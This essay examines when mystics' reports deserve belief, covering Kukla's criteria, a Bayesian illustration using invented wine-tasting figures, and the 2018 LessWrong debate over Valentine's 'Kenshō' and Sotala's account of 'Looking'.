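Mystics might also agree because people everywhere wish for the same things. And the agreement is weaker than it looks, because scholars mostly compare mystics whose accounts religious traditions have chosen to preserve. Kukla was convinced by James's comparison of mysticism with paranoia, which leads people to the opposite conclusions. Katz still maintains in a more recent article, *The mystical is culturally relative*, that mystics' accounts depend on their culture and religion. Kukla points out that a shared "pure consciousness event" would not help, since someone who has stopped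 perceiving anything cannot at the same moment be seeing how the world really is.

He suggests a better way to compare insights. A bilingual person can say whether a French sentence and a Japanese one have the same meaning, so a person whose experiences had satisfied both the Catholic Church and a Zen master might be able to say whether they had taught her the same thing. A few Catholic priests have qualified as Zen teachers, so they partly fit this description. But they would be comparing memories, and a priest who has spent decades in both traditions may want the two to agree.

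Signs of bias count against most mystics. Kukla imagines a shop that sells only one lawn mower. If one salesman on commission calls it the best on the market and another admits that it is the worst, the second is easier to believe, because he gains nothing by saying it. Mystics tend to bring excellent news, such as that death is unreal, and people also admire those who receive special truths. Kukla thinks mystics would be much more credible if they reported that anyone who understood the world would be filled with "fear and loathing". By this standard, the meditator who reports that there is no self is a little more credible than the yogi who reports an eternal soul, because far more people would be dismayed by the meditator's claim.

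That leaves the expert's track record. Mystics who could levitate at will and credited their insight for it would have a strong case, but the most respected ones warn their students against pursuing such powers. Some of them do have remarkable characters. Matthieu Ricard, a biologist who became a Buddhist monk, spent three weeks with an elderly Tibetan lama who taught him almost nothing in words but whose kindness and serenity impressed him deeply. Kukla also mentions the Vietnamese monks who set themselves on fire in protest and sat quietly as they burned.

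Kukla asks when remarkable behaviour is a sign of knowledge by imagining a novice who watches physicists set off enormous explosions. The explosions may be as involuntary as a shudder, or the physicists may have a knack, a recipe they found by trial and error, or a theory that predicts what will happen. The novice can distinguish these without learning any physics. If the explosions come when the physicists intend them, they are under control. If the physicists can write instructions that the novice can follow, they have more than a knack. If they can correctly predict the result of an untried procedure, they probably have a theory.

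The monks' courage is harder to classify. It never stops, so nobody can see whether they control it, and their instructions are for becoming a mystic, not for getting results as a novice. Kukla suggests that mystics could show a broader understanding by producing effects nobody had asked for, such as terrifying their students or being extraordinarily funny. The meditator could try the more modest test of predicting in writing what an unfamiliar exercise will do to a group of beginners. If he were right much more often than a psychologist, his sister would have reason to think that he understands something about minds, though perhaps not what he thinks he understands.

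Kukla adds a sixth kind of evidence, which he calls epistemic modesty. A person with this trait never asserts anything without excellent grounds, so she only ever says what everybody already knows. If she one day reports a flying saucer, her high standards are some reason to believe her, even though she has no record of surprising successes. Nobody has read the mystics with this in mind, and Kukla thinks that one very modest mystic might be enough. But while modesty protects against careless talk, a misleading mystical experience can still convince a careful person.

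Finally, Kukla considers whether to trust mystics by default, as people trust most reports. He thinks the strongest reason not to is that their claims are "just too good to be true", which makes wishful thinking a serious possibility. The best evidence in their favor is the extraordinary character of a few mystics. He concludes that reasonable people may disagree about whether this evidence is enough, and advises them to keep an open mind.

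### How far to move

An open-minded person can have almost any degree of doubt, so it helps to put numbers on the doubt. How far a report should move an outsider depends on how probable the claim was beforehand and on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 people in every 1,000 can taste the difference between two very similar wines, and that nine of those ten say so. Of the 990 who can't, 99 also say they can, because they are mistaken or want to impress. People with the ability are therefore nine times as likely to claim it as people without it (90% against 10%), a figure called the likelihood ratio. Altogether 108 people claim the ability and nine of them have it, so hearing a stranger make the claim should raise the probability that she has it from 1% to about 8%. A listener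 should not believe her yet, but 8% is high enough to justify testing her.

She then takes Fisher's test, with wine instead of tea, and sorts all eight glasses correctly. A guesser passes one time in 70. If anyone with the ability would pass, the nine people who have it all pass, along with about 1.4 of the 99 who don't. The probability that she has the ability is now 9/10.4, or about 86%. Without her report, the test would have raised it from 1% to only 41%, so her report was useful evidence, though far from enough on its own.

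These results assume a perfect experiment. If there is a 1% chance that she would pass because the glasses differ in some way the host has overlooked, the probability falls from 86% to about 79%.

Several independent witnesses can raise the probability of a claim as much as a test can. Suppose a host thinks there is a 1% chance that two bottles from the same cask taste different, and each guest is nine times as likely to report a difference if there is one. If three guests taste the wines separately and all report a difference, the odds are multiplied by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. The probability rises to about 88%, slightly higher than with one report and a perfect test. If two of the guests are only repeating what the third told them, their reports add nothing, and the probability is about 8%, the same as after one report.

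Most real witnesses are somewhere in between. Suppose a guest still has a 10% chance of reporting a difference that isn't there, but half of that chance comes from something that would mislead all three guests at once, such as glasses of different shapes. Three matching reports are then about 15 times as likely if the wines differ (73% against 5%), and the probability that they differ is only about 13%. Three meditators who learned from one teacher count as roughly one witness where their shared expectations could have shaped their reports. Meditators from three unconnected traditions could still all be misled by a quirk that every human brain shares.

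Reports from people who noticed nothing are evidence too. If a fourth guest tastes the wines separately and finds no difference, his report is nine times as likely if there is no difference as if there is one. It therefore cancels one of the other reports, and the probability of a difference falls from 88% to 45%. Agreement counts for more when the witnesses could easily have said different things. Three guests separately mentioning iron is stronger evidence than three calling the wine interesting.

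The same arithmetic applies to Kukla's worry about good news. If people like a claim so much that 30% of them would report it even if it were false, the likelihood ratio falls from nine to three, and one report raises a probability of 1% to only about 3%.

If no observation bears on a claim, people are equally likely to report it whether or not it is true. The likelihood ratio is then one, so even a thousand reports should leave the claim's probability unchanged. This may be true of the meditator's claim, if his retreat would have given people the same impression whether or not they had selves. But the claim's probability need not be low to begin with. If Hume's argument against a lasting self, which does not rely on meditation, persuades the sister that her brother is 40% likely to be right, she should stay at 40% after hearing about the retreat.

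### The dispute about *Kenshō*

Many of these questions came up in January 2018 on LessWrong, a forum for people who want to reason better. In *Kenshō*, Valentine (2018) announced that he had experienced enlightenment the previous September. The title is a Zen word for a first awakening, short of full attainment. He wrote that he fell over laughing and hardly stopped for two days because what he had seen was so obvious. People who had been through something similar understood him easily, but nearly everyone else was confused.

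Valentine explained the difficulty with a parable. In a world where people have forgotten how to look up from their phones, one person does it by accident and texts a friend called Alex to look up too. Alex asks what he should look up. Then he sends a photo of his phone, and finally types that he is looking up. Every instruction reaches him as text on the screen, so he tries to follow it on the screen. Valentine called the skill Alex lacks "Looking", and thought people who hadn't learned it would almost certainly misunderstand any description of it.

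In one of his own attempts, he told people that everything is fundamentally okay. Some took this to mean that nothing matters, and others that enlightened people always feel good. He meant neither, and said the sentence was more like an instruction than something to think. If that were all, he would be claiming only a skill, like whistling, and would have no truth to defend. But he also made two substantive claims, that everyone is in a way already enlightened and that people without the skill miss an entire kind of information about the world.

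A commenter called Ben replied that many people had recommended enlightenment to him without having much to show for it. He would be more impressed by "examples of things you have managed to do better as a result", such as a series of useful insights on an unrelated subject. Valentine compared this to asking the only person who understands mathematical proof to demonstrate its value to people who don't. But people who can't follow a proof can often check whether it is useful. Another commenter, Oli, suggested giving beginners false proofs that would confuse them, or physics puzzles that are easier to solve with proofs. Valentine had taught mathematics to future schoolteachers who saw no point in proofs. He got them interested by telling them that their own understanding would affect their pupils, a benefit they could appreciate without already valuing proofs.

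The parable has a similar weakness, because Alex doesn't have to understand looking up to find out that his friend can do something he can't. The friend could text Alex whenever Alex was about to walk into a lamp post, and be right every time. One commenter pointed out that people who looked up could also communicate by gestures, which would seem like telepathy to everyone else.

Valentine did give Ben a list of benefits. He said he could cut through confusion more easily, notice his own hidden motives, stay with other people's suffering, and work for 36 hours or more if he had to. He had repaired his friendship with a former partner he had treated badly. He was also rewriting material for reasoning workshops, and had correctly predicted that it would affect one group of participants particularly deeply.

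Said Achmiz, the most persistent critic, compared this to a baker who praises his new technique and mentions a marvellous cake but won't let anyone taste it. He considered the list vague and self-reported. Valentine answered, with growing exasperation, that his critics could not recognise the cake because they lacked the skill. Another commenter objected that a person with a deep truth and a person with an obscure muddle would look "very much alike" from outside.

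The last objection is the strongest, as the likelihood ratio shows. Most people would fail to understand Valentine whether he had found something they can't grasp or only had a powerful feeling of having understood. Some of his critics seemed to treat this failure as evidence against him, but it isn't, and his explanation of it isn't evidence for him either.

It would have been unreasonable to insist that Valentine convey in words what Looking is like, since nobody can do that for whistling. Achmiz agreed about whistling, but added that people hearing it for the first time notice immediately that something unusual has happened. It was therefore fair to ask what people who can Look do that others can't. Valentine protested that he was only pointing out a gap in how people usually come to know things, not trying to persuade anyone to seek enlightenment. Someone who asks so little of others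 owes them less evidence, but he still owed some reason to think that the usual ways of knowing miss something.

His critics didn't owe him years of meditation either. Oli offered to read his next posts with an open mind, for up to half an hour each, which seems about right for a claim with a small chance of being important.

Valentine's list only partly met the demand for results. Someone who merely felt wiser would also say that he cuts through confusion more easily, so an outsider learns almost nothing from that item. The 36 hours of work would be easy to test but would show only stamina. The restored friendship and the workshops are better evidence because they involved other people. His former partner could have confirmed the change, and he was already following up with some of the participants. But readers had only his account of both, as Achmiz pointed out, and nobody had recorded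 the prediction where they could check it.

Valentine was most impressed that people who had experienced kenshō recognised one another. He would describe some aspect of it, and they would agree and add details of their own. He could have tested this recognition without putting into words anything he thought words could not convey. A judge who can Look would put written questions to five people who say they can Look and five who have only read about it, without knowing which are which. A judge who was guessing would have a 1 in 252 chance of picking the right five. But success would not show that Looking gives anyone a truer view of the world.

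Some readers wanted an explanation they could understand without having had the experience. A commenter called Ruby asked Valentine to say what he had observed, how he thought the practice worked, and what should follow if he was right. Ruby pointed out that even an unconscious machine might learn what consciousness is good for by observing it from outside.

Kaj Sotala, another member of the forum, tried to supply such an account in March 2018, in *My attempt to explain Looking, insight meditation, and enlightenment in non-mysterious terms*. Sotala had meditated for several years but did not claim to be fully enlightened. He began with cognitive fusion, a term from psychotherapy for taking a thought or feeling as a plain fact about the world. Someone in a furious argument takes it as fact that the other person is entirely to blame. Later she may notice that this was a thought, which her anger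 made convincing. Sotala described Looking as a trained ability to notice fusion while it is happening, in ever subtler experiences, including the sense of being a self. He granted that reading about it would not give anyone the ability.

Sotala's account largely met Ruby's demand and suggests that Valentine was too pessimistic about words. A reader who has never meditated can understand what Sotala says the skill is and think of ways to test it, such as checking whether people who claim it calm down faster in an argument. The account offers much less support for Valentine's larger claims. A person who notices that "it is all her fault" is only a thought has not found out whose fault it was, and noticing the sense of self likewise does not show whether that sense is accurate.
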